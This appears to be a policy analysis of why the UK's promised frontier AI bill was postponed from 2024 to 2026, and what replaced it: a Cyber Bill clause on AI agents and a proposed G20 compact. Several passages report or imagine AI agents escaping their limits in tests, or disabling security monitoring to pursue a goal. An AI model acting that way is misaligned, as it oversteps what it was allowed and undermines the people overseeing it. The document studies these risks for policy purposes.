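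The government saw no conflict between the two messages. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would only use AI they could trust, so reducing the risks would help the economy. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services. Anthropic was one of the companies most likely to fall under the promised law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the government's press release that the company would continue to work with AISI.

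Trust is a reasonable argument for testing, but it does not settle whether testing should be compulsory. An institute with good scientists and no powers might reassure the public, at least until a company refused to cooperate with it.

Kyle had returned to the optimistic message by September 2025, shortly before he left the post. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, he told a City audience he hoped that Britain would become a country that "celebrates entrepreneurial zeal" (Kyle, 2025). City AM reported that regulators including Ofgem and the Civil Aviation Authority would get £2.7 million to try out AI themselves.

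### Kendall and regulation where AI is used

Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's. She put growth first, then better public services, then children's safety online and skills for a changing workforce. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) also records Onwurah asking her for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill before the government had developed a market in AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as they should). Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", which Onwurah said sounded like a no.

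Kendall's statement ruled out the comprehensive bill that Kyle had planned in June. But Labour's manifesto had never promised an all-encompassing law, and rules for a handful of developers would fit her description of a specific area quite well. She named growth, regulatory issues and protecting children online as the areas. She was willing to legislate on chatbots if the Online Safety Act did not cover them all, but she said nothing about the companies building the most powerful models.

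In 2026 Kendall worried about Britain depending on other countries for AI, whereas Kyle had worried in Munich about people losing control of it. In a speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Kendall warned that countries which failed to master the technology could lose control over their security and economic future. Her answer was a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. A stronger British industry might reduce that dependence, but British developers could lose control of their models as easily as developers in California.

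Ministers increasingly answered questions about a frontier law by defending regulation at the point of use. The argument was that a teacher planning a lesson and a company developing a drug might use the same model but need different safeguards. A minister made this argument for "context-specific regulation" in the Lords on 16 July 2026, according to Westminster Brief. The premiership was changing hands at the time, and one peer asked whether "the new Prime Minister" supported the approach, but the minister didn't answer that part of the question.

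*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, explains that the Conservatives had also relied on existing regulators, and that Labour had promised to fill the gap this left at the frontier. In November 2024, Vallance said existing regulators would oversee the users of AI and a new law would cover the developers. By 2026, ministers were answering questions about rules for developers by pointing to existing regulators' oversight of users.

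### Was the promise withdrawn?

Ministers seem to have stopped clearly restating the promise after Vallance did so in summer 2025, but none appears to have withdrawn it publicly while Starmer was prime minister.

In January 2026 an MP asked what progress the government had made on an AI bill and when it would publish one. Narayan replied that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions. He did not repeat Kyle and Vallance's commitment to legislate, although he could have done so without revealing anything about the next King's Speech.

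A month later, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no need to reform AISI, though he left the question open. This was probably the closest any minister came to abandoning part of the plan.

By June 2026 Lord Holmes was calling the government's policy "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal" in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*. That fairly described what ministers were saying, though they had never announced it as their policy.

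### The argument for taking care

Ministers defended the delay in scattered remarks, mostly by arguing that AI was changing quickly and that good rules took time. Starmer wanted regulation to be "proportionate and grounded in the science", and Vallance thought it was wrong to rush. Kendall came closest to an argument about speed on 8 July 2026, when MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked her how legislation could keep up with online harms. She said the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. Chatbots had hardly existed when the debate began. She feared that if Parliament made a lot of specific rules, "technology will find a way round it".

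The Tony Blair Institute explained more fully than ministers did why regulating AI was complex. Experts disagreed about which risks were most urgent, and nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to test them. These problems make it hard to write a detailed safety standard.

They are much less of a problem for the bill that Kyle described in December 2024, which would have given legal force to promises the companies had already made. A duty to submit a model for testing also does not need to list every danger in advance, because the testers can change what they look for. Ministers themselves made the task harder by adding copyright.

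Kendall's point about speed can also be used to argue against waiting, because if an act takes eight years to come fully into force, a government that expects to need one should start early. She told MPs in December 2025 that "if you waited until you had perfect evidence you would probably never act". By July 2026 she had decided to ban under-16s from social media, because the companies "had their chance to make it safe and they failed". She had some reason to treat frontier AI differently. Parents could already see the harm from social media, whereas the worst dangers of frontier AI were still mostly predictions, though Kyle had called those dangers catastrophic.

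The defence is hardest to reconcile with Labour's earlier statements about voluntary commitments. Kyle promised a statutory code before the election, and in November 2024 he still wanted one even though he thought the voluntary code was working. Its continued success was therefore no reason to leave it voluntary. Vallance is a partial exception because he defended voluntary testing and promised binding requirements in the same speech. The others needed to explain why legal force mattered less in 2026 than in 2024, but did not do so in any of these statements.

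## Why was the bill postponed?

No minister in Keir Starmer's government fully explained to Parliament why the bill was postponed. The evidence about motives comes from a few official documents, some on-the-record remarks and a lot of anonymous briefing. It suggests four possible causes: fear of the Trump administration, the search for investment, pressure from AI companies, and difficulty settling a policy while ministers changed.

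The first part of the delay cannot have been a response to Donald Trump's election victory. Peter Kyle promised on 26 July 2024 to consult "shortly", and no consultation had appeared when Trump won the American presidential election 102 days later. A minister's reason for having no law in December 2026 also does not establish why his predecessors hesitated in early 2025.

### Fear of Washington

The claim that ministers held the bill back to please Washington comes from anonymous Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian in February 2025. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* said there were three of them and reported that ministers were rethinking their approach because of US opposition to regulation. Computing wrote that fears of a backlash had "repeatedly delayed" the bill. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described the delay as an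 attempt to please the new US administration.

These accounts all seem to go back to the Guardian's story, so they do not corroborate one another. Statements from three people inside the governing party are still better evidence than an outsider's guess, but all three were anonymous, and no published document confirms what they said.

The timing of the postponement is consistent with US influence. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Kyle's original plan had closely resembled that order, so Britain would have imposed duties on American companies similar to those Trump had just lifted. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the AI Action Summit in Paris and said that countries should "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

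Later that month Trump issued a memorandum on foreign taxes and regulations that his administration thought discriminated against American companies. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the United States would investigate these measures and retaliate with tariffs.

A law for "the handful of companies" at the frontier could easily have drawn that accusation, as Britain's Digital Services Tax did. The tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, but only from firms with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from those users. Washington argued that this unfairly discriminated against American firms such as Google and Amazon. Labour wanted to spare small AI companies, and a threshold for frontier models that did so would have had a similar effect, because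 nearly all the large ones were American.

Kyle's behaviour fits the theory less well. He made his firmest promise of a bill on 6 November 2024, the day Trump's victory became clear, though he may have prepared the speech before he knew the result. On 3 February 2025, two weeks after the inauguration, he told Parliament that the government would deliver on its manifesto. The comprehensive bill he turned to in June is harder to explain, because it added copyright and so gave American developers more to object to. A minister who mainly wanted to avoid annoying Washington is unlikely to have chosen it, unless he expected it to take a very long time.

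#### The Paris declaration

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Starmer did not attend the summit. The refusal came about two weeks before the Guardian's story, which makes it and the bill's postponement look like parts of one policy, though they may not be.

The government officially gave a different reason for not signing the declaration. After answering a question on the subject in the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a peer that Britain agreed with much of the declaration. But the government felt that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

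This is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint. He thought Europe regulated too much, while the British government thought the declaration did too little about security, which is if anything a reason to have binding rules. Twycross was writing five months later, and a government that had wanted to please Washington would probably have looked for a more respectable reason to give, so her letter isn't proof of what ministers were thinking in February. But the declaration was not a law, and signing it would not have committed Britain to one. The refusal and the delay happened in the same month, but there is no good evidence of a closer connection.

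Twycross also wrote that the government still intended to legislate, but that the law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". She said it would be compatible with other countries' rules and keep the burden on businesses low.

Two months earlier a peer had asked how a future technology partnership with the United States would affect British AI regulation. The government's reply of 28 May 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, declined to comment on the scope of future talks but said it considered "international context" when making policy. These two replies are the nearest that ministers came in 2025 to acknowledging in writing that other countries influenced the bill. Neither shows that Washington asked for a delay, and a "global approach" could equally refer to the European Union.

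#### The technology agreement

The British and American governments signed a technology agreement on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The agreement came too late to have caused the delay reported in February or the change of plan in June, but it might have discouraged ministers from reviving the bill.

In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the US and UK governments said they intended to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law over the coming years. Hersey (2025), in *Where now for UK AI regulation*, wrote that Britain was "clearly expected" to move closer to America's deregulatory approach. He also noted that Britain had been in no rush to regulate AI anyway, which makes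 it difficult to say what the agreement changed.

The memorandum was a very weak legal constraint. It creates no binding obligations, and the cooperation it describes takes place "within the framework of applicable national legislation". Parliament could have passed a frontier AI law the day after the signing without breaching the memorandum. Either government could also withdraw by giving notice. Compulsory testing would not have prevented AISI and its American counterpart from improving their understanding of the most advanced models, which was one of the agreement's aims. When an MP asked about the agreement's legal status in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan replied that the governments had signed it as a memorandum of understanding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

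Ministers denied giving away British rules, but their denials were about other subjects. Westminster Brief's *UK-US Trade Agreement Digital Services Regulation* records that, after an earlier trade deal with the United States in 2025, a minister assured MPs that "online harms are never up for negotiation under this Government". Figueiredo and Hersey's *UK minister defends digital tax after Trump visit yields US tech investments* reports that Liz Kendall defended the Digital Services Tax the day before the technology deal was signed, and that she indicated the deal gave companies no guarantee of free access to copyrighted works for training. She does not seem to have given a similar assurance about the bill on frontier developers.

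The government largely kept the rules that Washington disliked. Kirkwood writes that the deal fell through almost immediately because of disputes over American farm products, online safety and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the digital tax and the online safety rules were still in dispute. Starmer's government had come close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs, but ultimately kept it.

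The lack of a visible concession on frontier AI is weak evidence that ministers didn't make one. Their record on the tax and the Online Safety Act is a poor guide, because both already existed and ministers would have had to remove them in public and defend the decision in Parliament. They could give up a bill they had never introduced by doing nothing.

#### Access to American models

Jonathan Reynolds gave the clearest explanation from a named minister much later, on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the difficulty would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reported that he also thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive. He saw much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China, and thought that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as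 having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

According to the Guardian, unnamed officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. Washington's temporary request that developers not share unreleased models with the institute gave them some reason to worry.

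Reynolds was in the Cabinet when the bill was first delayed, so he was in a position to know whether the same fear mattered then. But he was defending the policy of Andy Burnham's government, and he did not say that the fear had played a part in the earlier delay. His remarks are strong evidence that it mattered in December 2026, but they only suggest that it did in February 2025.

### Investment and growth

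From the beginning, the Starmer government wanted AI to raise economic growth, so that aim alone does not explain why the bill was postponed. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the government's first months. At about the same time, Kyle was presenting the frontier law as good for growth. Concern for growth could have caused the delay only if ministers later came to see the law as harmful to it.

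There are signs that they did so around January 2025, when the government published Clifford's plan and accepted its 50 recommendations. The plan envisioned Britain as an "AI Superpower" by 2030, with more data centres and much wider use of AI in public services. TechRepublic found little about safety in it. The chair of the competition regulator stepped down that month after ministers intervened, and Kirkwood writes that critics accused the government of jeopardising regulation to look friendly to business.

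The most direct evidence is again anonymous. City AM reported in February that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment in AI, particularly by American technology firms. It is hard to separate the government's desire for growth from its fear of Washington, because the companies that the law would bind were largely the same ones that might build data centres in Britain and that Trump had promised to defend.

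Kirkwood reports that the investment pledges accompanying the September 2025 agreement totalled £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, and names Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave among the investors. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were also obvious candidates for the "handful" of companies that Labour's manifesto promised to regulate. A bill prepared that autumn would have imposed new duties on companies whose investment the government had just celebrated.

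None of this proves that any company made its investment conditional on there being no bill. If ministers did delay the law to protect investment, they got a poor bargain, because companies have since abandoned some of their pledges. OpenAI pulled out in April 2026, even though the UK had no frontier AI law.

Some commentators have inferred the motive from the government's priorities. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, researchers on responsible technology, wrote in the New Statesman (2025) that the government's hesitancy seemed to come from "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". A broader criticism in The Political Quarterly was that Labour lacked a joined-up vision for the problems it faced and had "latched on" to AI as a solution. Both are plausible readings of the government's public statements, but they add no evidence about what ministers discussed in private.

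Estimates of the economic cost of caution don't apply very well to this bill either. TechRepublic cited a Microsoft report that found that taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. But the narrow bill would have bound only a few developers, so hospitals and small businesses could have adopted AI as quickly as before, unless developers had responded by withholding their models from Britain.

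The government was also slow with the parts of its growth agenda that loosened regulation. A year after the Action Plan, it had met 38 of the 50 recommendations but only half of those on regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026). It was still working with regulators on schemes that would let companies test AI products under supervision. If ministers had simply swapped safety rules for deregulation, the deregulation would probably have moved faster. Some of the delay to the frontier bill may not have been deliberate, since Britain is ordinarily slow to change how it regulates.

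### Pressure from companies

There is little evidence that AI companies lobbied against the bill, or that any such lobbying worked. Many people expected them to lobby, though, and it would be surprising if none had.

In May 2025, the Guardian analysed departments' published records of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Its findings led to accusations that a minister was too close to big technology companies. Kirkwood cites that analysis to support her statement that critics accused Starmer's government of prioritising those companies' views when consulting on policy.

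The lists show who had access to ministers, but they don't show whether a meeting about AI concerned the bill or something else, such as data centres, public contracts or copyright. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers consultants who lobby for clients. Companies that send their own employees don't have to register, so it doesn't supply the missing detail.

Technology companies could also have influenced policy without lobbying against a bill. Clifford came from the industry, as did the employee whom Faculty AI lent to Kyle's office before the election. Ministers who spent most of their time with people building and selling AI may have come to share their view of regulation. This suspicion is reasonable but nearly impossible to test, because such influence would not have required any particular letter or meeting.

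Mark Pritchard, a Conservative MP, made the accusation more directly in May 2026. He asked Kendall whether big technology companies were "so embedded in Government Departments and agencies" that ministers would not take tough action, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). He suggested that the previous Conservative government had the same conflict of interest. But he was asking about children's safety online, and he offered no evidence about the frontier bill.

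Kendall's policy on that subject counts somewhat against him. She told MPs that she intended to legislate on children's use of social media "if required, by the end of the year", according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, and by July she had decided on a ban for under-16s. Large American companies had strong reasons to oppose the ban, and Washington had already complained about Britain's online safety rules. So the government was willing to confront them when enough parents demanded it. No comparable group was demanding frontier AI rules in the spring of 2026, so less resistance might have been enough to stop a bill.

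It is also unclear how hard the companies would have fought the narrow version. Kyle had told them he would not raise the standard they had already accepted, and OpenAI endorsed legislation in 2026. They might have objected more strongly to compulsory testing, or to a permanent regulator that could ask for more later. Because there was no consultation, the companies never had to publish responses to the government's proposals, which would have been the easiest place to see what each of them wanted.

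### An unfinished policy and changing ministers

Before Trump's election, the bill was most likely delayed because the government had not worked out its policy. In July 2024, Bird & Bird guessed that ministers had not had time to "flesh out the detail" and had competing priorities. One of the two unnamed Labour sources from early 2025 supports that guess. If the other was right that a bill existed by Christmas, the obstacle by then was ministers' reluctance to introduce it rather than the drafting.

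The policy became harder to deliver from June 2025 because Kyle had tied it to copyright. Three months later Starmer replaced Kyle with Kendall. Narayan, who had been an MP for fourteen months according to UK Parliament, joined the department in the same reshuffle. Patrick Vallance stayed, but the two new ministers had not made the earlier promises about the bill, so they had less reason to be embarrassed about dropping them.

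Kendall quickly moved away from the plan. By mid-December, Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) had repeated a report by Politico's Tom Bristow that the bill looked very unlikely, and described Kendall as having "all but" confirmed this earlier that month. Ministers hoped to deal with harms from AI through online safety law and other measures.

The reshuffle can't have caused the first delay, which was public more than six months earlier, but it is a good explanation for why the bill did not return. The new secretary of state had inherited a comprehensive bill with no text and a copyright dispute attached, and could reasonably have decided to start with something smaller. She may have chosen chatbots and children's safety over frontier developers because voters cared more about them, or because the Online Safety Act gave her a law to amend.

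Starmer's political weakness is a less convincing cause. Ministers had apparently decided against an AI bill by early March 2026, when officials briefed the Financial Times. That was before Jones described Starmer, in the week of the King's Speech in May, as facing "undoubtedly his sternest political test yet". The government was also still strong enough to plan legislation on AI, and it included the Regulating for Growth Bill in its programme. However, Figueiredo (2026) pointed out in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that the programme left broader questions about regulating AI unresolved.

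The crisis may have mattered more afterwards. If Starmer's officials really were working on compulsory testing in his last months, he was badly placed to turn their work into a bill while fighting for his job. His successor then broke up the department responsible for it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). Any reorganisation on that scale would delay a bill by some months, but this one began two years after the promise, so it cannot explain the earlier postponements.

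### Which cause explains which delay

The evidence supports different causes at different times. The table gives the best-supported cause for each period and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Period | Best-supported cause | Evidence | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | The policy was unfinished | Lawyers' guess at the time; an unnamed Labour source later | Competition from other bills |
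| December 2024 to February 2025 | Fear of a backlash from Washington | Unnamed Labour sources; the dates fit closely | Fear of losing American investment |
| June to September 2025 | The merger with copyright | Kyle and other ministers, on the record | Continuing caution about Washington |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | New ministers preferred other measures | Kendall and Narayan, on the record | Copyright; investment; the technology agreement |
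| July to December 2026 | Fear of losing access to American models | Reynolds, on the record; unnamed officials | The break-up of the technology department |

Dependence on the United States is the best-supported cause. It is the only one cited both by people inside the governing party at the time of the first reported postponement and, later, by a Cabinet minister, Reynolds, speaking under his own name. In 2025 the party sources described a hostile administration and investors who might go elsewhere, whereas Reynolds was worried about losing the models themselves. Both fears arose because nearly all the companies Labour had promised to bind were foreign.

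Washington's influence does not fully explain the postponement. It cannot account for the missing consultation in the autumn of 2024, and it fits badly with Kyle's decision to plan a larger bill in June 2025. Kendall's preference for narrower measures is a better supported explanation for the period when the bill might have returned, although nobody outside government knows how much Washington influenced that preference.

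The search for investment probably reinforced the fear of Washington, but the only evidence that it delayed this bill comes from the same anonymous briefing. The evidence that lobbying delayed it is weaker still. Companies had access to ministers, and ministers did what at least some of those companies presumably wanted, but no published letter, meeting note or named witness connects the two.

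## What has Burnham's government done in place of the bill?

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and did not bring back the promised bill. His government strengthened its own cyber defences, added a clause on AI agents to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, and proposed an international agreement on AI safety. Only the clause could create new legal duties, and it will bind nobody until ministers write regulations under it.

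A law on testing still seemed possible that summer. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported on 6 August that Britain had "left the door open" to making developers submit frontier models for testing before release. The question had become more pressing because AI agents had been crossing boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations. Officials had reportedly worked on the same requirement under Keir Starmer, so the new government had earlier work to build on. But it published no proposal, and by December its business secretary was arguing against such a requirement.

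### Where the technology department's work went

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in his first week. Under Starmer, one secretary of state was responsible for AI policy, AISI and the promised bill, so MPs knew whom to ask about the delay. Several ministers now share those responsibilities.

Science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, belongs to both that department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. The Cabinet Office issued his main statement on AI in October, and Baroness Twycross, a Cabinet Office minister, repeated it in the Lords. The culture department, which has "Digital" in its name again, helped to publish the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences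 against growing AI risks* (2026). The release quotes the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd (Baroness Lloyd of Effra), who had defended the lack of a frontier AI bill to peers in June. A separate security minister was preparing a National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December.

Burnham also has an AI Taskforce that reports directly to him. Patrick Vallance chairs it. As science minister, he told the Lords in April 2025 that a consultation on AI legislation would open that year. Narayan described the taskforce as leading the government's wider work on AI, covering economic growth and resilience to the risks. He gave no timetable for its work and did not mention the promised bill.

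There is a reasonable case for running AI policy from the centre, because the same models affect hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and a prime minister can settle arguments between departments. But a bill needs a department to draft it, consult on it and defend it line by line in Parliament, and Burnham had just broken up the one responsible. In early October Breese described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

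### Narayan's statement of 12 October

Narayan set out the new government's plans in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. He repeated a warning he had given MPs on 7 September that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and added that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. Peter Kyle had used much the same reasoning in 2024 to argue for replacing the voluntary code with a statutory one, whereas Narayan used it to argue for more expertise inside government and better defences.

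The defences were the most developed part of the plan. In two pilot programmes, government teams had used frontier AI to search public-sector software for weaknesses, and had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension. This work should make public services harder to attack, whichever company built the attacker's model, but it places no requirements on AI developers.

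Planning for accidents with AI agents was at an earlier stage. Narayan said the government was taking "the first steps" towards working out how to respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office said such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

He also promised to explore verification, ways for outsiders to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a model. He thought British expertise in hardware could help. An international agreement on AI would probably need verification, because otherwise each government would have to trust the claims of companies in other countries.

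Testing remained voluntary. Narayan reported that the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King hosted leading developers, and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That was a success, but AISI would not have needed weeks of diplomacy if it had a legal right of access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

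Narayan used his strongest language in the press release, where he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. That standard is stricter than anything in Kyle's narrow bill, but it was only advice, and a developer that ignored it would not have broken any British law on frontier models. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) questioned whether the pledges went far enough.

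### The clause on AI agents

The statement also said the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Bill against AI risks, including loss of control. A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October and gave the bill its third reading on 2 November.

The bill mainly updates regulations from 2018 that require providers of essential services to protect their computer networks. The new clause lets ministers make further regulations, which would give them powers to deal with AI agents that may have escaped control. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, described what those powers might include. Put together with the rest of the bill, they would work roughly like this:

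1. Something compromises a relevant system, which broadly means a computer system that a regulated organisation relies on.
2. Ministers have reason to think that the compromise may stem from loss of control of an AI agent.
3. They use the powers in the regulations to investigate. They might inspect a company, test its platform or require it to test its model.
4. A company that does not comply may face a penalty.

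The word "may" in the second step matters because the inspection is meant to find out whether an agent has escaped control. If ministers had to prove that first, the power would be nearly useless.

A hospital might use an AI agent to manage its appointments, only for the agent to copy staff passwords and start changing patients' records. Under the bill's main rules, the organisation responsible would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The main rules would also cover a significant security breach that had not yet disrupted any service. The AI clause could add a power for ministers to find out why the agent behaved as it did, which the hospital probably could not do itself.

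Ministers will supply some of the clause's definitions in the regulations, and these will affect what the powers cover. An attack by an agent following a criminal's instructions might fall outside them, because somebody is controlling the agent. An agent is harder to classify if a hospital tells it to speed up a slow network and it switches off the security monitoring to do so. It is pursuing the goal it was given, but by a method nobody approved. A narrow definition of loss of control would exclude this case, although it is a fairly likely way for an accident to happen.

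For the most serious breaches of its main duties, the bill as introduced in November 2025 allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Regulations on AI agents might set a different limit. If they used the same one, a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion could be fined up to $80 million, compared with $60 million under the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

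None of this will happen soon. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow the amendment. Parliament must then approve the regulations, which it can reject but cannot normally amend. Labour's record on its last promised consultation on AI developers gives little reason for confidence about the timing.

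### Does the clause reach foreign developers?

Reports gave very different impressions of the amendment's scope. Smith wrote that it would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Telecompaper summarised it as a way to understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, and did not mention foreign developers.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill applies to in-scope organisations that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. Being based in California would therefore not exempt a developer.

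What matters is whether the developer is a "regulated person", a term that the bill defines in section 30, according to a Lords amendment paper published by UK Parliament. The organisations that the bill regulates fall into several groups:

- providers of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water
- data centres above a certain size
- large load controllers, which manage the flow of electricity to and from smart appliances
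- large and medium managed service providers, which offer continuing services such as remote IT support
- certain digital services, including cloud computing
- critical suppliers to these organisations

The bill that the Lords debated in July adds data centres, load controllers and managed service providers, but it has no separate category for companies that train powerful AI models. A minister explained the additions in the debate, which Westminster Brief reproduced. Managed service providers, for example, are attractive targets because they have deep access to their customers' systems.

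Smith based her argument on the last group. She wrote that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the developer could fall within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. That is possible, but a regulator would first have to designate the developer. The main test is whether the company supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, using systems whose failure could cause serious disruption. A developer whose model helps to run the electricity grid might well meet that test, but one whose chatbot helps the grid operator's staff to write emails probably would not.

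Smith also included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but this looks doubtful. If an energy company downloads a model from a public website and runs it on its own computers, the developer is not obviously supplying the company with anything, and a failure of the developer's systems would not stop the model from working.

Some frontier developers may come under the rules without being designated as critical suppliers. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, which the 2018 regulations already cover, so they are probably regulated for that part of their business. A lawyer might argue that selling access to a model over the internet is a cloud service too. If a regulator or court accepted that, OpenAI and Anthropic could also be covered.

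The clause could reach some foreign developers, but Smith's description of powers over AI companies anywhere in the world is too broad. The bill covers a developer because of the services it provides in Britain, regardless of how capable its model is. It could cover the developer of a fairly weak agent that controls a water company's pumps, but it would not cover a laboratory with the world's most capable model and no British customers. The OpenAI test in July 2026, in which several agents escaped their limits, would be covered only if the agents had compromised a system that the British rules protect.

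The bill allows ministers to bring new activities under regulation later without another act, but they have not announced a plan to add the training of frontier models.

Smith also objected that friction over regulation could delay access to American models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The figures show that delays are a real problem, but Britain had no frontier AI law when they happened, so other rules or commercial decisions must have caused them.

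### A late addition to a slow bill

Smith also complained that Parliament would have little chance to examine the clause. The Commons had passed the bill on 16 June, and the Lords had finished their committee stage on 3 September, according to UK Parliament's page for the bill. Ministers tabled the clause more than six weeks later, and peers had seven days to study it before agreeing to it.

She expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity for scrutiny in either House. MPs got another on 24 November, when they considered all the Lords' changes. They voted that day on whether to reject one of them, amendment 108, according to Ayes and Noes (2026), a website that tracks MPs' votes. But debates at this stage are usually short, and MPs had many amendments to consider.

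The bill was still not law on 6 December. Business Quarter reported that the Lords were due to consider it again the next day. Burnham's government had promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should also apply to government services.

The speed of the amendment makes the delay to the promised bill look more like a choice. In one week, ministers went from considering stronger rules on AI agents to tabling a clause in Parliament. This was possible partly because the clause leaves the difficult decisions for later, but the government could have done the same with the frontier bill at any point since 2024.

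### The Manchester Compact

Burnham explained his wider plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. He said the speed and nature of a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing.

Burnham was more worried about what might come next. After talking to AISI and the heads of AI laboratories, he told MPs that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and that systems that improved themselves without human direction could change in ways people did not fully understand and could not be sure of controlling. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, quoted him as saying that the world was "at the tipping point". AISI had written to him about the growing risks in a letter dated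 the day before, which he asked the institute to publish.

No Labour prime minister had described the danger so gravely. Kyle's warning in Munich had come from a departmental minister. Burnham's response was to propose a Manchester Compact, an agreement that Britain would seek through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester that November. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the agreement:

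- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails resemble the duties that Kyle proposed in opposition. The first instead describes how an AI system should behave, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for the most advanced models. The fourth is so general that almost any government could accept it.

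Burnham did not say who the independent experts would be, what counts as an incident, or what would happen to a developer that refused to cooperate. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those details might cover some of these points. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

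The committee also asked him whether he would introduce an AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He accepted that the Cyber Bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, although it provides a way to add requirements. The government set no date for a separate bill.

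An international agreement would be useful because a dangerous model trained in one country can cause harm in any other, and a company that faces the same rules everywhere has less reason to avoid any particular market. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement supported by both governments would do far more than a British law alone.

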